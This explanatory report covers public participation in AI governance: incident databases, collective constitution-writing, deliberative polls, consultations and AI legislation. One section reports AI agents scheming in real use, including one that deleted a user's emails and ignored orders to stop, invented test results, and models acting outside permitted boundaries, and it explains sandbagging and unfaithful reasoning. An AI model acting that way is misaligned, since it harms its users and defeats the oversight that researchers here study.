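Lawyers have repeatedly filed documents that cite cases an AI system made up. A judge can discover this by looking for the case in the law reports, without knowing how a language model works. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) summarizes the additions made from May to July 2026 to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The additions include several such filings, and in two of them the court itself identified the errors.

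Local knowledge has a similar use. Reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases, most of which foreign media had barely covered or had missed. At least 15 of the 148 new entries came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Other countries may have just as many incidents that nobody has looked for. Atherton has asked for more reports from non-English sources, and a volunteer who reads Albanian can supply them without knowing how to program.

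### What happens to the reports

The computer scientist Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping to do for AI what accident records had done for aviation. Volunteers submit news articles and other documents, and human editors decide which to include. Incident numbers had reached 1,697 by 21 September 2026, according to the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger collection that uses software to gather and sort news reports. It contained about 17,000 incidents and hazards that month, according to OECD figures. Hazards are events that could plausibly lead to harm.

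A small group of people contributes to the volunteer database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people, an average of 40 each. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), however, found that most contributors had submitted one report and a handful had submitted hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors.

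Deciding what to count is also a problem for both collections. The OECD's software groups articles about the same event within a four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later can be counted as a second incident. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged these two databases with a third, removed duplicates and reports without actual harm, and were left with 9,001 incidents since 2016. Many of those remain allegations. The volunteer database accepts reports of an "alleged harm or near harm", and its editors can't send investigators to find out what went wrong.

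Even an accurate count of incidents wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Reports to the volunteer database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME*, but the use of AI and press interest in it also grew. American regulators require companies to report self-driving car crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues found 1,021 reported in 2025, up from 537 in 2024. But they estimate that the cars drove about 187 million miles, up from 57 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. For most uses of AI, nobody publishes a comparable measure of how much it is used.

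The most serious weakness is that little happens after someone files a report. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had an official response from a company or other party allegedly responsible, even though the database had begun asking for responses. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to American financial regulators and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor, the database's founder, blames legal liability, since a company that keeps a frank record of the harm it causes may have to hand that record to people who sue it. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o quickly because its own users were complaining loudly about its main product, but a single report about an obscure hiring tool doesn't put that kind of pressure on a company.

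### What users cannot see

Some users have caught AI systems doing things more worrying than flattery. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its users or developers don't share. From 3.4 million posts, they identified 698 separate incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated orders to stop. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, while posts about possible scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion alone probably doesn't explain the increase.

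The evidence for each incident is weaker. About three-quarters of the incidents scored 5 out of 9, the lowest score that counted. A score of 5 allowed for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about the poster's credibility. Screenshots are also easy to fake. The project has continued, and had recorded more than 1,600 incidents for 2026 when Eastern Eye (2026) reported on it. Most of the posts came from software developers, who may know little about AI safety but aren't typical members of the public.

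The search also shows which faults escape notice. Users noticed missing emails and invented test results, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear cases of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's written account of its thinking differs from how it really reached an answer, and no sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Users see only the answer, so a model that hides its abilities looks to them just like one that lacks them. Telling the two apart takes controlled experiments or access to the model's internal workings. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that companies also share few records of how their deployed systems behave, even with outside experts.

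The public also usually discovers problems after a system's release. Only 2% of the incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* happened before release. When AI models broke out of their permitted boundaries and acted against real computer systems in the summer of 2026, AI companies and British government testers reported it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Finding out after release may be good enough for a fault like sycophancy, but not for a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

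AI is also taking over some of the work that careful volunteers could once have done. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to decide which posts were credible. On a sample of 52 posts, it agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Allmendinger and colleagues had a later Claude model classify all 9,001 incidents, and people checked a sample. As AI does more of the safety research, more of the remaining human work is judging whether its results are right. Someone who can't follow an experiment can judge only whether the write-up is convincing, and sycophancy shows how unreliable that judgment is.

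### McAleese's list

In 2025 Stephen McAleese, who writes about AI safety, listed ways average people could help. By "average" he meant people like the readers of the forum LessWrong, who know far more about AI than most people. He suggested they learn about the subject, talk and write about it, join specialist forums, test models or review research, donate, protest, and avoid doing harm.

Several of these amount to becoming an expert. A useful literature review requires someone who can tell a good paper from a bad one, especially now that AI can produce a fluent draft in minutes. One reader objected that the forum didn't need many comments from new users. Testing models is a partial exception, since anyone can have an informal conversation with a model, which McAleese counted as a simple form of testing.

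Donating and protesting require no expertise, but they don't use lay knowledge either. McAleese put worldwide spending on reducing existential risk from AI at about $100 million a year, so it would take a million donations of $100 to double that. Donors would still need somebody to pick good projects, so he pointed them to a specialist fund as well as to individual projects. Of the suggested actions, talking to friends makes the most use of what ordinary people know, because they know what their friends care about.

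People can also help by reporting faults, as users did in April 2025, though McAleese left this out. Reporting a fault takes a few minutes and no training. A public link to the conversation is better evidence than a screenshot, because the user can't edit what the model wrote.

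## What happened when companies and governments asked the public about AI?

People who rate a chatbot's answers can influence its behaviour without seeing the principles its makers want it to follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, let about 1,000 Americans propose such principles. Other companies, universities and governments have since tried surveys, weekend discussions, a citizens' assembly and open calls for comment. Participants often learned something, and some of their answers were sensible and clear, but far fewer of those answers changed a product or a law.

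### Writing a constitution by vote

Anthropic trained its early Claude models partly by a method called Constitutional AI. A model writes two answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle drawn at random from a written list, called the constitution. These choices then supply a reward signal for training, as thumbs-up clicks did for GPT-4o. Anthropic's staff had compiled the company's own list from sources such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they made a second list from the public's answers:

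1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had produced more junk.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with.
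3. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as reporting crimes. That left 275 statements.
4. Software sorted the voters into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. The researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other group that did. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
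5. They merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished list had 75 principles.

Multiplying the two shares stops a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other, and a statement has 95% support in the large group and 50% in the small one. Four in five voters agree with it, but it scores about 0.48, below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement could reach the cut-off with roughly 85% support in both groups. The statements that failed included one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A proposal that AI should be an ordained minister also got little support.

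Although the vote total was large, each of the 275 statements received at most about 140 votes on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. If 80% of those 50 people agreed, the true figure for the whole group could easily have been 70% or 90%, so some statements near the cut-off must have passed or failed by chance. At least nine of the researchers' own 21 statements reappear in the final constitution, some almost word for word, though the researchers thought the 21 had probably made little difference. Voters were free to reject them, but it is easier to approve a well-drafted sentence than to think of a new one.

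Participants also voted alone, without any discussion, and nobody asked them what an AI should do when two principles conflict, for instance when an honest answer would be unkind.

### What the public's rules changed

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than bad. It had no close match for Anthropic's principles about medical advice or about what is suitable for children.

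Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness score | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which are best known from chess. They come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the answer they preferred. A gap of 22 points means people would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution as the more harmless about 53% of the time, a difference that was only just statistically significant. So the public's rules did not make the model less able, though they may have made it very slightly less harmless.

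The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a test for stereotyping. The test describes an ambiguous situation and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype to answer a question about it. For example, an old man and a young man are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the question is which of them is bad with technology. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The improvement was comparatively large on disability, which may reflect the public's interest in accessibility. Only one model was trained on each constitution, so it is hard to know how much of the difference would remain if the training were repeated.

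When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's rules explained why it was real, while the other model declined to give a view. But some effects were probably not what voters had in mind. The public's model also refused to tell a very scary story about death. One of its principles was to choose the response that is "least scary", though probably few of the people who agreed with this meant to ban scary stories. They might have noticed the problem if they had seen sample answers, which Huang and colleagues suggest for future attempts.

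The instructions had told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab," and in a small way they did. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights. In January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains the reasons for its rules. Anthropic's staff wrote it, with comments from outside experts and Claude models, and did not put it to a public vote. The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on rules from the public, but Anthropic did not adopt the method for its main products.

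### OpenAI and its Model Spec

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One of them used GPT-4 to turn points on which people agreed into draft policies, which experts and the public then revised before a final vote. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, ran the process three times with Americans, on what an AI assistant should say about medical advice, vaccines and wars. Each run took about two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000. Between 75% and 81% of people supported the resulting guidelines. (Other researchers have proposed AI agents that would deliberate on people's behalf.)

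Cost is therefore a weak excuse for not asking the public about a model's behaviour. But a policy can win wide support because it is good or because it is vague, and a final vote on the whole text doesn't show which.

OpenAI later asked the public about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It began with pilot studies of around 1,000 people, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. It found that they largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement and participants from more than 50 countries.

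The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how contentious the questions were. It would be very low if people were judging whether a chatbot should help with a murder, but very high if they were judging jokes about religion. Also, 1,000 people from 50 countries is an average of 20 from each, too few to represent any one country's views.

OpenAI nonetheless published a rule, asked people about it and then changed it, which few sponsors of such exercises have done. The company decided which disagreements deserved a change, so the public only advised. Changing the document also doesn't guarantee that the models will follow it. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made its model flatter users.

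OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in public feedback of this kind.

### A weekend of discussion for Meta

A deliberative poll lets people learn about an issue and argue about it. Organisers survey a representative sample, provide balanced briefing papers, arrange small-group discussions, let the groups question experts, and then repeat the survey. A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the steps between them, which helps show how much people's answers would have changed anyway.

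Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a community forum with Meta in October 2023 on how chatbots should treat their users. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part, and another 1,108 served as controls. Meta chose the countries, all of which have many Meta users. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes 166 small groups that met by video, with software as the moderator.

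The American participants changed their minds on several proposals:

| Share of American participants in favour | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may use past conversations without telling the user | 43.7% | 34.0% | −9.7 |
| Chatbots may use them if users know and can delete them | 67.3% | 78.0% | +10.7 |
| A chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that role | 42.7% | 58.3% | +15.6 |
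| Chatbots may seem as human as possible without telling the user | 23.4% | 18.7% | −4.7 |

Most of the new supporters of entertaining chatbots had probably been undecided rather than opposed, since the share of Americans who answered "don't know" fell by 10.6 points while opposition fell by only 2.7. But support for the secret use of past conversations fell by 9.7 points and opposition rose by 16.1, so at least some people who had accepted the idea must have stopped accepting it.

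Discussion and better information did not lead people in every country to the same view. The share of Spaniards who wanted humanlike chatbots rose by 16 points, from 37.7% to 53.7%, while the share changed by 4 points or less in each of the other three countries.

Chang and colleagues tested what participants learned by asking five factual questions before and after. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose by 20.5 points in Germany, 16.4 in Spain, 15.6 in the United States and 7.4 in Brazil. But only 37.3% of American participants could pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work afterwards, up from 29.5%, and in Brazil that share fell slightly. People don't need that knowledge to decide whether a company may reuse their conversations, but they would need it to choose between tests for dangerous capabilities.

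The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, by 4 to 9 percentage points in each country. Discussing a technology does not always make people think better of it. In Britain's "GM Nation?" debate, for example, members of the small groups became, on the whole, more worried about the risks of genetically modified crops.

All these figures are changes among participants, with changes among the controls not subtracted. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used the control groups to examine what discussion adds, looking at whether people changed places relative to one another. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If their ratings become 4, 5 and 6, they have moved closer together but kept the same order. If instead the first person moves to 8 and the third to 2, the group disagrees as much as before, but two people have reversed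 their views.

Goyal and colleagues measured this with a statistic called Kendall's tau. It is the share of pairs of people who kept their order minus the share who swapped places, so it equals 1 if nobody swapped. In the 2023 forum, participants changed places more than the controls did on 93% of the questions. In an earlier Meta forum on virtual worlds, with more than 6,000 people, they did so on 97%. The controls' answers consistently moved closer together, perhaps because people thought again about their first answers. Participants' answers moved closer together on some issues and further apart on others. These results suggest that discussion made people reconsider, but they give little reason to expect people to agree afterward.

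It is much less clear that Meta acted on what it heard. After the discussions, which Meta paid for, between 73% and 78% of participants in each country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship rather than romance, even for adults. Almost two years later, in August 2025, Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

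### From chatbots to agents

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has since held similar events about newer products. One, on wearable AI devices, involved 300 Americans and 250 Indians, according to the lab's *AI Wearables*. Another, in November 2025, was about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for their users. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part, and that the companies involved were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft.

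Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of letting them handle medical or financial matters. They became more open to these uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also preferred an agent that asks about a user's cultural norms to one that guesses them.

A rule that an agent must get approval before spending someone's money is usable because a company can build it and a tester can check it. It is harder to tell whether the forum changed anyone's plans. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of what the company was already focusing on. More companies were due to join a second forum in 2026, so they evidently find the exercise worthwhile, though they may value it as much for customer research as for sharing decisions with the public.

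### A poll about a law that was already in trouble

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on the Colorado AI Act, a 2024 state law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or accept as a tenant. The law required companies to tell people before using such a system and to explain the decision afterwards. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, the rights of consumers, and the duties of the companies that make or use these systems. The poll did not cover generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

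The Colorado group had only 52 people, so its percentages have a margin of error of about 14 points. If 60% of the group supported a rule, support in the state could have been anywhere from 46% to 74%. A legislator who disliked the result could easily have dismissed it for that reason.

Colorado was about to rewrite the law when the poll was taken. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the industry had criticised the law, attempts to amend it had stalled, and Governor Jared Polis had called a special session of the legislature in August 2025. Polis convened a working group in the month of the poll. It met behind closed doors, and its members included the head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. By March 2026 they had unanimously agreed on a replacement, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on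 fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The state then passed a narrower law.

The two processes ran at the same time, but only the working group had the governor's backing, and it could offer him an agreement that business would accept. The 254 people in the poll had only an informed opinion to give, and nobody in power had promised to respond to it. The rewrite shows no clear sign of their influence.

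### Forty citizens in Lausanne

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who meet over several days to write their own recommendations. EPFL, a Swiss technical university in Lausanne, held one on AI over two weekends in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that EPFL wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a survey, and 177 said they were free and willing to attend all four days. EPFL then picked 40 of them by weighted lottery.

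The lottery corrected some of the bias among the volunteers. University graduates made up 44% of the people who answered the survey and 49% of the volunteers, but only 37.5% of the assembly. The lottery could not correct for the low number of volunteers, who were 2.5% of the people who received a letter.

Members spent the first weekend listening to experts and politicians and grouping their concerns into eight clusters. On the second weekend they reduced these to five issues, wrote proposals for each, and argued over the wording as it appeared on a large screen. EPFL counts 20 proposals, although the English version of its report lists 19. They include:

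- a new federal office for AI
- a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses
- a label to certify that a human made something
- an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers follow ethical rules
- a task force against AI-assisted cybercrime
- more money for social activities such as scouting, theatre and local sport, so that people don't spend their lives with machines.

A parliament could already debate the proposal for a federal AI office. The tax would be harder to draft, because someone would have to work out which job losses AI had caused. Other proposals, such as adapting training to changes in work, are closer to aims than policies. Cambridge's citizen board on genetic engineering wrote more precise rules in 1977, but it had spent over four months on a single kind of research, while the Swiss assembly had four days to cover all of AI.

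The 39 members who filled in an exit survey gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality and, on average, said they viewed AI more favourably than before. EPFL organised the event, one of its professors gave the introductory lecture, and one of the proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research at EPFL and other institutions. An organiser without a stake in the result would have left less room for doubt, but the members may simply have wanted to fund institutions they trusted. In the earlier survey, 57% of people already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies.

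The assembly had no formal power. EPFL calls the proposals a working basis for further discussion and plans to look for ways to bring them into future debates. The Cambridge board started in a stronger position because the city council had asked for it and was waiting for its answer.

### Open calls for comment

Governments more often consult the public by publishing a document and inviting anyone to respond. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three such consultations about AI.

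| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Safe and responsible AI | National AI roadmap | Open model weights |
| **Time to respond** | About two months | About a week | About five weeks |
| **Responses** | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| **Share from individuals** | 36% of those published | 1.4% | 74% |

That is roughly one response for every 50,000 people in Australia, every 700,000 in Colombia and every million in the United States. A few hundred people can represent a country fairly well if they're chosen at random, but these people chose themselves, and many were already insiders. In Colombia, 57.5% of the responses came from academics.

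The governments did little to attract anyone else. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the invitation. One respondent complained that it was hard to find. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Australia made more effort, holding a town hall that 345 people attended online and a series of smaller meetings. Its consultation coincided with the official report on Robodebt, a scandal in which the government unlawfully used an automated system to demand money from welfare recipients. That may have made Australians more eager to comment on AI.

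Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was responsive to what people told it. The evidence is strong for Colombia, which published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft and no indication of what had changed. The ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments carefully and used them, but six days is little time to do that.

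The verdict seems harsh on Australia, because its government did respond, though modestly. It published an interim response that matched people's concerns with planned measures, and it set up a temporary group of experts to advise on safeguards after submitters had asked for specialist oversight.

In the United States, the NTIA asked whether companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or modify the model. Many anonymous commenters strongly favoured openness. In July 2024 the agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being, but wanted the government to watch for risks. The commenters broadly got what they wanted, but because the agency did not explain how their comments had affected its report, outsiders cannot tell whether the comments changed its view or it already agreed with them.

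### Who chose the questions?

Sponsors acted most readily on the public's answers when they controlled the rules in question and could easily change them. OpenAI could edit its Model Spec, and Anthropic could add a principle about disability. But the companies also chose the questions. They asked how a chatbot or an agent should behave, not whether they should build a more powerful one or how fast, so participants who wanted AI development to slow down could not vote for that. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not cover a company's own governance, and they worried that it might distract from that governance.

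The question people were asked probably also affected how much they said about catastrophic risk. In Anthropic's constitution, 15 of the 58 principles concern threats to humanity or an AI's desire for power, self-preservation or an identity of its own. By a fairly generous count, only four of the public's 75 principles do. They tell the model not to control people, not to threaten humanity, not to be jealous of humans, and to respect human autonomy. Since the AI judge draws principles at random, it would use one of these for about 26% of its choices under Anthropic's rules and 5% under the public's. A company that replaced its experts' list with the public's could therefore lose much of its guidance on these risks, though this doesn't show that the public's model was more dangerous, because such principles may mostly affect how a chatbot talks about itself.

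The voters approved a statement, supplied by the researchers, that AI should not act in a way that might threaten humanity, but they proposed few like it themselves. Similarly, in 2026, many more American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction than ranked it among their top issues.

Much the same thing happened at the Swiss assembly, which chose its own issues. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members began their report with the motto "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself. Yet none of their proposals mentions frontier models or tests for dangerous capabilities. The introductory lecture had covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. The politicians who spoke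 that day discussed data security, regulation and Switzerland's digital independence. People who are worried about losing control of AI may need to hear what could be done about it before they can recommend anything.

The US government's call for comment on model weights came closest of these exercises to asking about a catastrophic risk. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and other people can remove the safeguards. The notice had 52 sub-questions, and 326 people and organisations replied.

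## Has public pressure changed what governments and AI companies do?

Nobody had to respond to the people who deliberated about Colorado's AI law. Voters have more leverage because they can remove legislators, and a legislator who fears losing office may act long before an election. Customers can leave a company, and its staff can protest or resign. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for AI that analysed drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025, so even a successful protest may not have a lasting effect.

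### How closely does policy follow opinion?

American policy loosely follows public opinion. In 1983, the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined several hundred changes in opinion since the 1930s. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half that would be expected if the two were unrelated. In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies across the states and found that a state's policy matched what most of its residents wanted only about half the time. Both studies found a closer match on issues that mattered more to voters.

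Changing a policy is also harder than keeping it. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found in 2014 that when 80% of Americans wanted a change in federal policy, they got it about 43% of the time.

Pepper Culpepper, who studies business and politics, argues that companies usually get their way in "quiet politics", the politics of technical matters that few voters follow. Legislators depend on the companies' expertise and risk little by listening to them. AI safety was one of these matters until recently. McGuire writes in *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that AI policy was a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election.

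This evidence suggests that the public can block a law more easily than it can get one passed, and that it probably has the most influence when many people are paying attention.

### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote it so that states would have to suspend their AI laws to qualify for certain federal broadband money.

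Opponents of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that it would weaken laws protecting children and musicians. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she soon abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn insisted on a recorded one. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

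The vote count makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Two days earlier, a five-year moratorium had still seemed possible, and Cruz voted to remove the moratorium only once he knew he had lost. But according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, he explained that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter," which suggests that senators were afraid of voters.

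State officials and advocacy groups provided most of the opposition, and the officials were also defending their own powers. The public probably helped by making it politically safe to oppose. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy.

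The victory was incomplete. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' restraint in regulating AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Sanders and Schneier go too far when they write that this one "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI. But the White House stopped a bill in Utah with only a letter, without needing a vote in the U.S. Senate. The bill, proposed by a Republican legislator, would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and would have protected whistleblowers. It passed its committee unanimously, but in February 2026 the White House told Utah's lawmakers that it was "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026).

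### Three state safety bills

California's SB 1047 had public support and still failed. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to prevent catastrophes such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. In three polls by the AI Policy Institute in the summer of 2024, support among Californians ranged from 59% to 70%. The state's Chamber of Commerce found only 28% in favour, but it told respondents that the bill would make small startups pay fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". A governor has little to fear from public opinion that depends so heavily on how a bill is described. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes.

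Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended more transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice, and Newsom signed it a year to the day after the veto. New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law before signing it in December.

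| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety plan** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, usually | 72 hours |
| **Ability to shut a model down** | Yes | No | No |
| **Outside audits** | Yes | No | No |
| **Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models** | Yes | No | No |

SB 1047 and SB 53 were both popular, so public support can't explain why Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. The main differences were that SB 53 required less of companies and that experts Newsom had chosen had done preparatory work for it. Anthropic also endorsed it. Public concern may still explain why Newsom wanted to sign a bill at all, since he could have vetoed SB 1047 and done nothing more. So public pressure may have helped put safety on the agenda, while companies and experts decided how strict the rules would be.

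### Safety measures that nobody marched for

Insiders had already obtained some measures without much public demand. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to Biden's worries. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute the following month to test frontier models. The public did play a small part, since the pause letter and the statement on extinction had made news that spring, but no election depended on the order or the institute.

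Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He had promised this during the campaign, and it lost him no support among voters who weren't thinking about AI. The American testing institute that Biden's officials had created survived under a new name, with less emphasis on safety. Its British counterpart survived a change of government, although ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. British government testers were still finding dangerous behaviour in AI models in the summer of 2026.

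The executive order was fragile partly because a president can revoke a predecessor's orders, whatever the public thinks. An act of Congress would have been more durable, but much harder to pass without public demand. The British institute didn't need that demand because both main parties found its work useful. But it depended heavily on companies' cooperation, and finding a model dangerous would not give it the power to stop the release.

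### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within a day, at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, responded by calling for regulation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). Newsom announced the next day that he had signed two AI bills. The legislature must already have passed them, so Coxon could have influenced the timing of the announcement but not the bills' content.

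Congress did less. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, tried to pass a bill that would require a "kill switch" for AI systems that went wrong, but Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. According to RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026), Kennedy said his Republican colleagues had no appetite for regulating AI. The Republican leader, John Thune, blamed Democrats for holding up a different bill that a committee had passed in 2024. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks on AI safety had also stalled by the end of the month.

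Lawmakers moved faster on the cost of electricity. The House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to make technology companies pay for the power lines and plants that data centres need, but only required state regulators to consider such a rule. In the Senate, the bill got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. It failed because most Democrats saw it as an attempt to save its sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, from defeat, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Block Data Center Bill Designed to Boost Husted’s Campaign*. Fear of voters had produced the nearly unanimous House vote, but the bill was very weak and did not address AI safety.

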